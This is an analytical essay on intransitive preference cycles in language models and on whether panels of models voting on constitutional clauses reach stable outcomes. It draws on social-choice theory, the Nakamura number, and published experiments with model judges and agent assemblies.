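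The true figure may be well below the limit, because many cycles involve only lower-ranked alternatives. Suppose each cycle involves three neighbours in an otherwise clear ranking and is equally likely to occur anywhere in it. Then only a cycle among the top three leaves the model without a best alternative. With m alternatives and a cycle rate of c, the chance of this is about c × m(m − 1)/6. At a cycle rate of 1 per cent, that is 2 per cent for four clauses and 15 per cent for ten.

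*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) calculates the cycle rate for each document that a judge assesses, and the share of documents with at least one cycle. That share is the more useful number because, with forced choices, it is an upper limit on the share of documents without a best alternative, however many items there are. A judge that makes forced choices and gives no cyclic answers on a document has a complete ranking, and therefore a best alternative.

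It would be even better to count the agendas that have no best alternative. This requires no new experiments where models have already compared every pair on an agenda. Each of Wang and colleagues' 20 groups of ten questions is such an agenda, though a count would still need to allow for position bias.

### Why close options are the hard case

When two options are almost equally attractive, a model's answer can vary by chance, and a few such answers can form a cycle. Suppose a model has a consistent score for every option and only its individual answers vary. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to describe such choices, the odds of choosing A over C are the odds of choosing A over B multiplied by the odds of choosing B over C. If the model chooses A over B and B over C 60 per cent of the time each, a single round of answers on the three pairs forms a cycle 22 per cent of the time.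 The cycle rate falls to 2 per cent if it makes each of those choices 90 per cent of the time, and to 0.02 per cent if it makes each 99 per cent of the time.

None of these cycles reflects a cyclic preference in the underlying scores. Repeating each comparison enough times and taking the majority answer would restore the ranking, but close pairs need many repetitions. The calculation also implies that more decisive answers would reduce the cycle rate even if the underlying preferences were no more consistent. This may be another reason why capable models have fewer cycles, since Wang and colleagues found that preferences become stronger as capability increases, with a correlation of 0.51 on the questions.

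Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo gave cyclic answers more than ten times as often when comparing three chatbots of similar quality as when comparing three of very different quality. Among triples drawn from a wider set of 20 chatbots, non-transitivity was also highest when the chatbots were about equally good.

A panel's final shortlist is likely to contain close options, because the obviously bad clauses will have gone already. Even on a long agenda, whether a model has a best clause depends on how close its leading clauses are. Suppose a model is indifferent between its top three clauses out of ten and clearly ranks the other seven. If chance settles its forced choices among the top three, it will have no best clause a quarter of the time. Its cycle rate will average only 0.2 per cent, since at most one of the 120 triples can be cyclic, so an experimenter who looked only at that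 rate would conclude that the model was almost perfectly consistent.

Leaving close pairs undecided avoids many of these cycles. One method is to count a preference only if the model gives the same answer in both orders. For the three similar chatbots, GPT-4-Turbo gave consistent answers on all three pairs for 217 of the 805 instructions, and only one of those 217 had a cycle. The other 22 cycles each included a preference that changed with the order, so this method would leave at least one pair undecided in each and reduce the number of cycles from 23 to 1.

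The drawback is that 588 of the 805 instructions would then have at least one undecided pair, and in a vote on clauses, undecided pairs favour the clause already in force. But on pairs where the model's answer depends on the order, the panel would have learned little about the clauses from the model's vote for change.

Undecided pairs also make the cycle rate a less reliable guide to whether a model has a best clause. Suppose a model prefers a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, but is undecided between a and c and between b and d. No three of these clauses form a cycle, so the model's cycle rate is zero, yet it has no best clause. The limit in the table still holds if the experimenter calculates the cycle rate from the forced choices before dropping the unreliable preferences, because dropping preferences never removes a best alternative. If the experimenter drops them first, the limit no longer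 applies, and the only safe check is to look for a best alternative directly.

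## Whether one model's cycles come from several orderings

Repeating each question removes only the cycles that come from chance. The rest may come from a model that follows a consistent ranking of the clauses each time it answers, but not always the same ranking. If it uses the rankings abc, bca and cab equally often, it will choose a over b, b over c and c over a, each two thirds of the time, as in Condorcet's paradox with rankings in place of voters.

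Chawla and colleagues call this picture a "parliament of thoughts". They find it plausible because developers train models on text by millions of authors with incompatible values, then on feedback from many people who may apply different standards. If they are right, the quota argument for the whole panel also applies to a single model's cycles.

### Testing for a single ordering

Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, the person a runaway car should hit, the US city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in each task, under four prompts and in both orders.

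The first test was for strong stochastic transitivity. If a model chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, this condition requires it to choose a over c at least as often as it makes either of those choices. A model will satisfy the condition if it has one score for each item, adds independent noise from the same distribution to every score, and picks the item with the higher total.

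A model can violate the condition without having a cycle, as the win rates for care, sanctity and fairness showed. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) calls the condition very demanding.

For each triple, Chawla and colleagues measured how far the choices fell short of the condition, then averaged the shortfalls. To estimate how much shortfall sampling error alone produces, they fitted a curve relating the chance that one item beats another to the gap between their overall win rates, requiring only that the curve never fall, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly every case, the real shortfall was larger than the simulated ones. The excess also appeared when they analysed each combination of prompt and order separately, so neither pooling prompts nor position bias fully explains it. The median excess ranged from 0.02 to 9.2 percentage points across the 28 pairings of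 model and task.

Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering, however noisy, could produce these answers, but that holds only if the noise is the same kind for every item. They count the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted among those the test rejects, but that model lets the noise vary from item to item. Suppose the scores for a, b and c average 2, 1 and 0, with variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 15.5. The model then chooses a over b 84 per cent of the time, b over c 60 per cent, and a over c only 69 per cent, which violates the condition even though there is a single underlying ranking.

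The same issue has come up with frogs. Natenzon (2015), in *Comment on "Irrationality in mate choice revealed by túngara frogs"*, argues that mate choices which looked irrational make sense if some pairs of options are easier to compare than others. Pairs of clauses could easily differ in this way too.

A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence. *Identifying nontransitive preferences* points out that a single utility can never produce one if the noise is symmetric, even when the noise differs from pair to pair. Chawla and colleagues report one such cycle, in which GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred sacrificing the old woman to sacrificing the athlete. Their main statistic does not distinguish such cycles from milder violations.

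### How many orderings the mixture model finds

Chawla and colleagues then fitted a model with up to five sets of scores. It assumes that the language model draws one set for each comparison, with fixed probabilities, and usually chooses by the Bradley–Terry odds for that set. Sometimes the language model instead ignores the scores and picks either option with equal probability. The fitted model allows for this because language models often say they are picking at random.

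They summarise the result as an effective number of orderings. This is 1 if a single set has all the weight and 2 if two sets have half each. For people answering the moral dilemmas, three sets had weights of 59, 26 and 15 per cent, which gives 2.57. The language models ranged from 1.00 to 4.89:

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
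| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The four asterisks mark fits in which the algorithm did not settle reliably on an answer. The highest figures also need caution because they are close to the maximum of five. On artificial data, the method recovered up to four orderings well but did worse with five.

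To check for overfitting, Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted them from the rest. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden pairs at least as well as a single ordering did. The gains were largest for moral dilemmas and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and populations, even though the table shows several orderings for most models on those last two tasks.

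A model can have several orderings without having several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one because it was confused about a fact. A model could be confused about the meaning of a clause in the same way.

The mixture also leaves part of the original puzzle unexplained. In eight of the 28 fits the effective number is 1.00, and a single set of scores with coin tosses satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Yet the answers behind those eight fits violated it too. OLMo's answers on half-lives had one of the five largest excesses, 7.7 percentage points, although their fit had only one ordering. Cyclic preferences or comparisons of unequal difficulty might account for this. The prediction test can't distinguish between these explanations, because Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single orderings,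 not with a model that allows a preference to be cyclic in itself.

### A limit on the sum around a triple

A simple test can separate some of these explanations. Any ordering of the clauses agrees with at most two of the three preferences a over b, b over c and c over a, since agreeing with all three would be a cycle. If the model's answers come from a mixture of orderings, the frequencies of these three preferences therefore add up to at most 2.

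A mixture of orderings can produce frequencies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, which add up to 1.8. For example, the model could draw abc, bca and cab 80 per cent of the time and their reverses the other 20 per cent, with equal shares within each group. No mixture can produce frequencies of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, which add up to 2.7.

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, illustrate the limit with a student whose adviser chooses where they meet. The adviser picks the alumni center over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni center, and makes each of these choices two thirds of the time. Her choices cycle because she teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the nearer place. A second adviser makes the first two choices 90 per cent of the time and picks the coffee shop over the alumni center 30 per cent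 of the time. His majority choices contain no cycle, but the three frequencies add up to 2.1, so no pattern of changing locations could explain them.

As the second adviser shows, a sum above 2 is not enough to establish a cyclic preference. A model might always choose a over b and b over c, and toss a coin between a and c. Its sum is 2.5, but its preference is merely intransitive, and Nakamura's theorem covers it. The possibilities compare as follows:

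| Source of the choices | Can the majority choices form a cycle? | Largest possible sum |
|---|---|---|
| One ordering, same independent noise on every score | no | 2 |
| One ordering, symmetric noise that varies by pair | no | 2.5 |
| Mixture of orderings | yes | 2 |
| Mixture of acyclic preferences, with a fair coin for undecided pairs | yes | 2.5 |
| Preference that is cyclic in itself | yes | 3 |

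Only the last of these can produce a sum above 2.5. Noise and mixtures are hard to separate, because noise that is correlated across items can imitate a mixture. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) credits Block and Marschak with showing in 1960 that random utilities, in the general sense, are equivalent to a mixture of orderings. Chawla and colleagues accept that their method cannot distinguish the two without further assumptions.

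But a low sum does not rule out a cyclic preference. A model that follows the cycle a third of the time and otherwise answers at random has the same frequencies as the first adviser. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) criticised Regenwetter and colleagues for relying on overall frequencies, which can hide intransitive states, and favoured looking at patterns of answers. Simulations in *Note on Birnbaum and Wan (2020)* support this criticism, since tests based on the sum failed to tell transitive from intransitive sources. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) countered that Birnbaum's tests of whether people answer each question independently had unknown error rates.

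Independent answers are easier to get with language models, because a researcher can ask each question in a new conversation. The researcher could also ask all three questions in one response. A model that draws one ordering per response would then never give a cycle, but a model with a cyclic preference would, unless it changed an answer to make the three consistent.

### Which published data allow the test

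Chawla and colleagues mostly report averages over triples, which are not enough to apply the limit. It can be applied to the win rates for care, sanctity and fairness from *The Staircase of Ethics*. For DeepSeek-V3 these add up to 0.59 + 0.57 + 0.48 = 1.64, so a mixture of orderings could explain them, though they don't form a majority cycle because 0.48 is below half.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2025) applied a version of the test to ten Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. The models chose between gambles in sets of five, and with five or fewer options, a mixture of orderings only has to satisfy the limit on every triple. Of 300 cases, 10 showed substantial evidence against a mixture, and one showed substantial evidence against a transitive majority preference. These results seem to support the mixture reading,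 but the models are old, and choices close to fifty-fifty pass automatically because the three probabilities in each triple add up to about 1.5, which is within the limit.

The best evidence comes from Wasson and colleagues, and it suggests that a model's cycles don't come from a mixture of rankings. With seven moral principles, the limit on triples is necessary for such a mixture but no longer sufficient, so they had a computer check whether any weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings could reproduce a model's 21 choice probabilities. Of the 60 sets, 13 passed, all of them among the 36 that fitted a single ranking at a cut-off of one half. A mixture could not explain the choices in any of the 24 sets with a cyclic triple, which is a serious problem for the mixture reading because it is meant to explain cycles.

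It is not decisive, however, because a set fails if any part of it is inconsistent with a mixture, so the failure may not come from the cyclic triple. Nearly deterministic choices can fail too. If a model chooses a over b and b over c 99 per cent of the time, and c over a 10 per cent, the sum is 2.08. GPT-5.2 failed on sets where it followed one ranking at least 90 per cent of the time on every pair. Each set also used only one order of presentation, so position bias may have raised some sums.

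Wasson and colleagues have published all 60 sets of probabilities, so anyone could average the probabilities across the two orders for each group of questions and add up the frequencies around each cyclic triple. Their averages pool all 12 sets for each model, which makes the test much easier to pass. Gemini failed on every separate set but passed on the pooled data. Three other models also passed on the pooled data, after passing on fewer than half of their separate sets. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixtures to answers combined across prompts and orders, so pooling may have helped those mixtures in the same way.

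Llama 4's choices did not fit a mixture of orderings even when pooled, with cycles in 11 of its 35 triples. If several sets of data each fit such a mixture, their average does too, so pooling cannot have caused this failure. Llama 4 is therefore the best candidate in these data for a preference that is itself cyclic.

### Recording only large majorities

If a model's answers come from a mixture of orderings, a panel can prevent cycles with a frequency cut-off. For an agenda of m clauses, the panel records a strict preference for x over y only if the model chooses x more than (m − 1)/m of the time.

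1. Suppose the recorded preferences contained a circle of k clauses, where k is at most m.
2. Each link in the circle would have a frequency above (m − 1)/m, which is at least (k − 1)/k. The k frequencies would therefore add up to more than k − 1.
3. Every ordering agrees with at most k − 1 links of a circle, so under a mixture the frequencies cannot add up to more than k − 1.
4. So there is no such circle, and the model has a best clause.

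This is the earlier quota formula, with one model's orderings as the voters. The cut-off is two thirds for three clauses, three quarters for four and 90 per cent for ten. No lower cut-off rules out every cycle, because a model that draws equally often from the m rotations of a ranking of m clauses has a cycle in which each preference occurs with a frequency of exactly (m − 1)/m. If the model also chooses between undecided pairs at random, with equal probability, the cut-off must rise to five sixths for three clauses and seven eighths for four.

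The proof concerns the model's true frequencies, but a panel has only a sample. Suppose the true frequencies are all two thirds and the panel asks about each pair 20 times. There is an 11 per cent chance that the model will give at least 14 answers in favour of each of the three links and so appear cyclic. Requiring at least 16 answers for each link reduces this to about 0.3 per cent.

The higher cut-off leaves more pairs undecided. Suppose five models each choose clause a over b, c and d 70 per cent of the time. With a cut-off of one half, a is the only stable clause. With the three-quarters cut-off for four clauses, the panel records no preference for a over any other clause, and if the models are no more decided about the other pairs, all four clauses are in the core. The panel then keeps whichever clause is already in force, even though every model usually chooses a over each alternative.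 This could happen often. In Wasson and colleagues' data, only 8 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking with every pair decided at 90 per cent.

The cut-off also does not remove a strong cyclic preference. A model with a frequency of 0.9 on each of the three pairs in a cycle is still cyclic at a cut-off of two thirds or five sixths.

### Asking for a full ranking

A panel could ask each model to rank the whole agenda in one response instead of comparing pairs. A ranking cannot contain a cycle, so Nakamura's original theorem applies to the ballots whatever produces the model's pairwise answers. The panel would also need to ask each model only one question.

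Models can rank options, but their rankings are not very stable. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) tested five models on 1,140 exam questions. Each model ranked the four answers to each question twice, once from best to worst and once from worst to best. In a pilot test, under 1 per cent of rankings repeated an option. But the two rankings agreed completely on only 28 per cent of questions for GPT-3.5 and 45 per cent for GPT-4o, the best of the five. They agreed on the top answer more often, on 61 to 85 per cent of questions, and the top answer matters most for a stable clause. Removing one answer, especially the correct one, also changed the order of the rest. These models are old, and exam questions have right answers, so the figures for clauses today could be quite different.

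A model's ranking may also contradict its own pairwise choices. If those choices form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one of them, and it is then unclear whether the ranking or the pairwise choice reflects the model's preference.

One argument for using the ranking is that the model sees the entire agenda at once, as Kumabe and Mihara assume in their theorem. It has to weigh all the clauses together, whereas in separate questions it might judge one pair on safety and the next on helpfulness. Elections with ranked ballots also accept a voter's ranking, even though the voter might have answered differently if asked about only two of the candidates.

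Requiring a strict ranking guarantees consistency even from a model that orders the clauses at random, so an acyclic ballot is no evidence of a coherent preference. It also does not let the model report that it is undecided. And if a model's cycles come from a mixture of orderings, each ranking is only one draw from that mixture. Suppose all five models draw abc, bca and cab independently, with equal chances. Under the four-of-five rule, every round of ballots has a stable clause. But if a is in force, at least four models will rank c above it in 46 per cent of rounds. Nakamura's theorem guarantees a clause that is stable on the ballots already cast, but new ballots may remove it. If the panel instead recorded how often each model ranked one clause above another, and counted only frequencies above two thirds as strict preferences, it would find none here and would keep a.

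I think the pairwise answers are better treated as the model's vote if the panel allows later challenges to the winning clause, but if the panel settles everything by ranked ballot, the ranking is the vote. Collecting both would also test the mixture reading, under which the model should rank a above b about as often as it picks a over b in pairwise questions.

Nottingham, in *Model AI decision-making through Markov chains, not utility functions*, repeats a distinction between strong preferences, which persist through reasonable changes of wording and context, and weak ones, which are averages that flip under different conditions. A panel could apply this by recording a preference only when a model's ranking and its usual pairwise answer agree. The recorded preferences are then part of a ranking, so they contain no cycle even if the model's pairwise preference is itself cyclic. Suppose such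 a model prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, but ranks the clauses a, b, c. The panel then drops the preference for c over a, and a becomes the model's best clause. But a is secure only if the panel never holds a vote between a and c.

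## How language models vote in panels and assemblies

The rate at which one model has cyclic preferences is not enough to predict how often a panel of five will have several cyclic members at once, because the models may be cyclic over the same clauses. If they are, the panel loses its guarantee of a stable choice more often than the individual rates suggest.

### Nine judges worth about two votes

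For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli gave nine models from seven families the same 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. Most of the questions asked how two sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and 100 people had already answered each of them. An answer counted as an error if it differed from the one most people gave. Kohli then measured how strongly the errors of each pair of models correlated. On the main dataset the average correlation, ρ, was 0.39. A formula from survey sampling converts this into the number of independent voters who would supply as much information as k correlated ones:

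effective votes = k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2.6, where ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge.

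Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The pair with the most similar errors was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9. Having the models reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.46. In another test, the judges picked the better of two chatbot answers, which is closer to a vote between two clauses. The correlation in that test was 0.44, and the effective number of votes from the nine judges was 2.0.

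Kohli measured shared errors. The questions don't form triples, so the data can't show whether two models have the same preference cycle. A vote on clauses also has no correct answer, so voters can't make errors of this kind. The 2.2 effective votes can't replace n in the formula for the Nakamura number, which depends only on the voting rule. Correlation instead affects how often several voters violate the theorem's assumption together.

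Similar preferences can also make a panel more stable, and they do harm only when the models share a cycle. Wang and colleagues found that models largely agree on which tasks they prefer, with median rank correlations between pairs of models ranging from 0.46 for individual work tasks to 0.79 for categories of question. If five models have the same ranking, any finite agenda has a stable clause under any quota, because no model will vote to replace their shared favourite.

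### Independent voters and copies

With three clauses and the four-of-five rule, the guarantee fails as soon as two models are cyclic. Suppose each model is cyclic in 1 per cent of votes. If the models are independent, the chance that at least two are cyclic is

1 − 0.99⁵ − 5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 per cent. If all five are copies of one model and always answer alike, either all of them are cyclic or none is, so the chance is 1 per cent.

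The difference is much larger for votes in which the core is actually empty. Two independent cyclic models empty the core only if their cycles also run in the same direction and the other three voters hold exactly the rankings required. If each cycle is equally likely to run in either direction and the other rankings are random, as in the earlier illustration, the core is empty in about one vote in 70,000. Copies that share a cycle empty the core every time they are cyclic, whatever the other voters' rankings.

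| Five voters, three clauses | Independent models | Copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| At least two are cyclic | 0.1% of votes | 1% of votes |
| Core is empty under four of five | about 1 in 70,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Core is empty under unanimity | less than 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 |

Unanimity gives independent models almost complete protection, because it fails only if all five are cyclic at once. It gives copies none.

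A real panel would probably fall between these extremes. Nobody seems to have measured the correlation between models' cycles. If it matched Kohli's figure of 0.39 for errors, at least two of the five models would be cyclic in about 1.3 per cent of votes under the beta-binomial distribution, a standard model of correlated yes-or-no events. That is slightly more often than with copies, because two or three models could also be cyclic without the others. A moderate correlation would therefore remove the advantage of independence on this measure, though the core would still be empty less often than with copies.

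If copies of a model answer the questions separately, cycles that come from chance will mostly differ from copy to copy, but a consistent cyclic preference will appear in all of them, and repeating the questions won't remove it.

### Experiments in which models vote

Copies of a model don't always vote alike, especially if each has something different to gain. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents drafted laws for four disputes about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car, and then voted on the drafts. An agent earned ten points if its draft won and five if the vote was tied. In groups of five copies of Llama 2, agents voted for their own draft 87 per cent of the time. They ran on the same model, but each had a different draft to promote. The calculation for copies therefore applies only when all the voters face the same question and none has a proposal of its own at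 stake.

Three other experiments had models vote on rules or public projects. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) let agents amend the rules they lived under while they played games about shared resources, cooperation and trade. *Can AI agents make law?* (Ricaud and Galushko, 2026) staged 40 assemblies to write a constitution for a community of AI agents. In each assembly, one model played all the characters, including a Libertarian, a Pragmatist and, in half the sessions, an authoritarian called the Hegemon. *Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024; final version in *EPJ Data Science*, 2026) had six models imitate real voters in US elections and in the Swiss city of Aarau, where residents voted on how to spend public money.

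| Study | Voters | Alternatives | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hota and Jokinen | Ten different models, or five copies of one | The drafts from that round | One vote each | A winner in 90 of 120 rounds with mixed models |
| Niranjani and colleagues | Up to six copies of GPT-OSS-120B | The rules in force against each amendment | More votes for than against | Agents' own rules did worse than rules found by automated search in two of three games |
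| Ricaud and Galushko | Five or six characters played by one model | Each clause, for or against | Simple majority | 40 draft constitutions with 627 clauses and many protections in common |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Models imitating thousands of real voters | Two candidates, 5 projects or 33 projects | Majority, or one of three budget rules | Collective results closer to the real ones than individual ballots were |

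None of these studies tested whether the outcome, or any other alternative, was undominated, though two use terms that could suggest otherwise. Niranjani and colleagues report a "Stability Score", which rewards productivity and survival and subtracts a penalty for harm. It doesn't measure whether the agents would vote to replace their rules. Majumdar and colleagues report that models' choices were "transitive" 71 to 76 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for people, where "transitive" means that a voter's choices matched across two ballot formats, such as approving projects and giving them points. A model could fail this test without having a cycle on any ballot. The comparison also favours people, because in the real vote the researchers derived the simpler ballots from the points people had given, so those ballots could hardly conflict.

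The ballots usually contain too little information to find the core. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, the characters voted for or against each clause but never chose between two rival clauses. A character that approved both did not show which it preferred. A cycle needs at least three options, so none of the 3,447 for-or-against votes could have revealed one.

NomicLaw's ballots record each agent's favourite, which is more useful. If agents vote for their best alternatives, the votes are enough to find the core without majority dissatisfaction. With ten agents and a quota of six, a draft belongs to that core if at least five agents vote for it. Hota and Jokinen have published their logs, so anyone could count how often this happened. But an agent might vote tactically to earn points instead of voting for its best alternative.

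Hota and Jokinen also report that agents changed their vote from one round to the next 72 per cent of the time in the mixed groups and 43 per cent of the time in the groups of copies. Every round brought new drafts, so these changes are not evidence of unstable preferences. Group size probably explains part of the difference. If a change means voting for a different agent's draft, an agent voting at random would change 90 per cent of the time in a group of ten and 80 per cent of the time in a group of five.

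Giving one model several characters doesn't reliably produce independent voters. The Hegemon character voted against 94 per cent of clauses when Z-AI's model played it, but against none when Mistral's did. Ricaud and Galushko found that Mistral's Hegemon was already making cooperative proposals before the debate began, so the other characters had not persuaded it to cooperate. Among the ordinary characters, the Libertarian voted against 15 per cent of clauses and the Pragmatist against 2 per cent.

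Majumdar and colleagues offer some evidence that individual errors can partly cancel out. The models reproduced 84.5 per cent of real voters' choices between two candidates, but only 28 per cent of their pairwise preferences among five projects and 6 per cent among 33. The winning projects matched the real winners much better, at about 70 per cent on average under two rules designed to represent voters proportionally. This is encouraging for using models to stand in for absent voters, but it provides little evidence about stability, since a panel can reproduce a human decision that a majority would vote to replace.

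### Amendments as a walk

In amendment voting, the panel starts with the clause in force and replaces it whenever a winning coalition prefers another. Each new clause therefore dominates the one it replaces, and the panel can settle permanently only on a clause in the core.

If all the voters have acyclic preferences and m is smaller than ν, the walk always ends. Ishikawa and Nakamura's version of the theorem implies that a dominance cycle then needs at least ν alternatives, more than the agenda contains. The panel therefore can never return to a clause it has left, so it makes at most m − 1 changes.

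Kumabe and Mihara's weaker assumption, that each voter has a best alternative, guarantees that a stable clause exists, but not that the panel will reach it. In the earlier four-of-five example, the two cyclic models liked d best and the other three put it last. Clause d was stable, but only two models would vote to adopt it. A panel that starts at a can move to c, then b, then back to a, but it will never reach d. So acyclic preferences still matter to a panel that makes decisions by amendment.

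When the core is empty, some amendment can always pass, so the result depends on the order of proposals and the stopping rule. For example, if the same five models vote without clause d, starting with clause a in force and passing one amendment in each round, the panel has clause c after four rounds and clause b after eight. Niranjani and colleagues used four rounds of amendment in two of their games and eight in the third.

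If the panel instead considers each rival only once, the winner depends on the order. When b comes up first, it loses to a, and then c replaces a. When c comes up first, it replaces a, and then b replaces c. Whoever sets the order can therefore make either b or c win without changing any votes.

There is some evidence that order affects models' collective decisions, but none that empty cores are the reason. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the voting method and option order influenced the results when GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 voted. In Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies, the character that always proposed first supplied 36 per cent of the clauses whose origin they could trace, compared with about 15 per cent for most of the others. They attribute this to its proposing first, which resulted from the alphabetical order of the file names. But this character, a digital rights expert,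 also had reference documents that most of the others lacked. Position bias could produce such order effects even if the core were not empty.

A set of rules may also survive only because nobody proposes the alternative that would defeat it. Niranjani and colleagues report that in 30 runs, agents writing their own rules never proposed that players pay to punish those who contribute too little, although one of their rules did set a 5 per cent penalty for low contributions. The automated search did find such a punishment rule, and the constitution that included it scored higher in the cooperation game. Because the agents never voted on the rule, nobody knows whether they would have adopted it.

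A direct test would take fairly little computation. After the last round, a researcher could take the final rules and some earlier or rejected versions, and have each agent compare every pair in both orders. With six agents and four versions, comparing each pair ten times in each order would take 720 questions. The agents' memories and circumstances would have to stay fixed during the questioning. In Niranjani and colleagues' games, an overseer removed an agent every ten turns, so a return to an old rule could reflect a change of voters instead of a cycle.

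### How packages use up the bound

So far each alternative has been a single clause, but a constitution usually contains several. If r clauses are optional and compatible with one another, each can be included or left out, giving 2^r possible constitutions. Any two of these may be put to a vote against each other, so 2^r must be smaller than ν.

Simple majority with five or more voters is therefore safe for one optional clause but not two, and the four-of-five rule is safe for two but not three. When no voter has a veto, ν cannot exceed the number of voters, so a rule that is safe for r optional clauses needs at least 2^r + 1 voters.

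| Optional clauses | Possible constitutions | Fewest voters without a veto | Share of votes must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 8 | 9 | 7/8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1,025 | 1,023/1,024 |

With ten clauses and 1,025 voters, a change would need 1,024 votes for the stability guarantee to hold. Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies had only five or six voters, and their constitutions averaged about 16 clauses, which makes 65,536 combinations. In Niranjani and colleagues' games, six agents could propose up to 12 amendments in a round. If all six voted, an amendment needed four votes, so the Nakamura number ν was 3 and the guarantee covered only the current rules and one alternative.

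Leaving out nonsensical combinations shortens the agenda. Clauses a, b, c and d in the running example are rivals, so only one can be chosen, which gives four possible constitutions instead of 16. A veto removes the limit if the voter who holds it has a best constitution. But a model that usually has a favourite among three clauses may not have one among 1,024 constitutions, many of which differ only slightly.

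### Voting on one clause at a time

A panel can avoid these numbers by voting on each clause separately, as Ricaud and Galushko's assemblies did. If no model's view of a clause depends on which other clauses are in the constitution, ten clauses become ten agendas with two options each. Any rule with a ν of at least 3 then gives a stable answer for every clause.

However, the resulting constitution may not be stable as a whole. Suppose five models vote on three clauses by simple majority and care equally about each:

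| Model | Clause 1 | Clause 2 | Clause 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | for | against | against |
| 2 | against | for | against |
| 3 | against | against | for |
| 4 | for | for | for |
| 5 | for | for | for |

Each clause passes by three votes to two. But models 1, 2 and 3 each dislike two of the three clauses, so they would rather have none than all three. A proposal to repeal all three therefore also passes by three votes to two. Any constitution that lacks a clause would lose to a proposal to add it, because three models want each clause. The core is therefore empty, even though the clauses don't interact and every model has consistent preferences.

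A higher quota doesn't remove the problem. Under the four-of-five rule, suppose models 1 and 2 strongly want clause 1 and mildly dislike clause 2, models 3 and 4 have the opposite preferences, and model 5 dislikes both. Each clause fails on its own with two votes, but a proposal to adopt both passes with four. With four possible constitutions and a ν of 5, the theorem leads one to expect a stable constitution. The one with both clauses is stable, but voting on one clause at a time never reaches it. So the results of clause-by-clause voting are safe from being overturned only if the rules forbid proposals that change several clauses at once. This may be sensible, but it rules out compromises that nearly everyone would accept.

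Clauses often interact. In Niranjani and colleagues' cooperation game, one rule told every player to contribute ten tokens and another penalised anyone who contributed fewer. The second rule makes much more sense alongside the first. Ricaud and Galushko report that when the Pragmatist voted against a clause, it usually objected to how the constitution fitted together, not to the values in the clause.

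Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used models to extract lists of principles from people's choices between chatbot answers, then applied each list to new pairs of answers in two ways. In one, a model read the whole list and picked an answer. In the other, a model judged which answer each principle favoured, and the answer favoured by more principles won. The two methods agreed only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. Rewriting the principles to make them clearer and more widely applicable raised agreement to 78 per cent. The effect of a principle therefore seems to depend partly on how a model combines it with the rest.

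This is indirect evidence about voting, because the models were applying principles, not choosing which to adopt. Some of the disagreement may also be noise. When the same model judged which answer a principle favoured, its verdicts agreed only 81 per cent of the time. Different models agreed 73 per cent of the time, so members of a mixed panel may vote for the same clause but expect it to have different effects.

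When clauses interact, voting on them one at a time can lead a panel back to the constitution it started with. Suppose one optional clause tells the system to ask what a request is for, and another tells it to pass doubtful requests to a human. A majority might vote to add the first clause, then add the second, then drop the first because the human can ask, and then drop the second because it takes too long. This can happen under simple majority even if every model has a complete ranking of the four constitutions. With such rankings, it cannot happen under the four-of-five rule, by the earlier count of 15 objections against 16.

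A panel could therefore vote on interacting clauses as a group and on everything else separately. Under the four-of-five rule, each group could contain two optional clauses if every model has a best combination within the group and the panel bars proposals that combine clauses from different groups.
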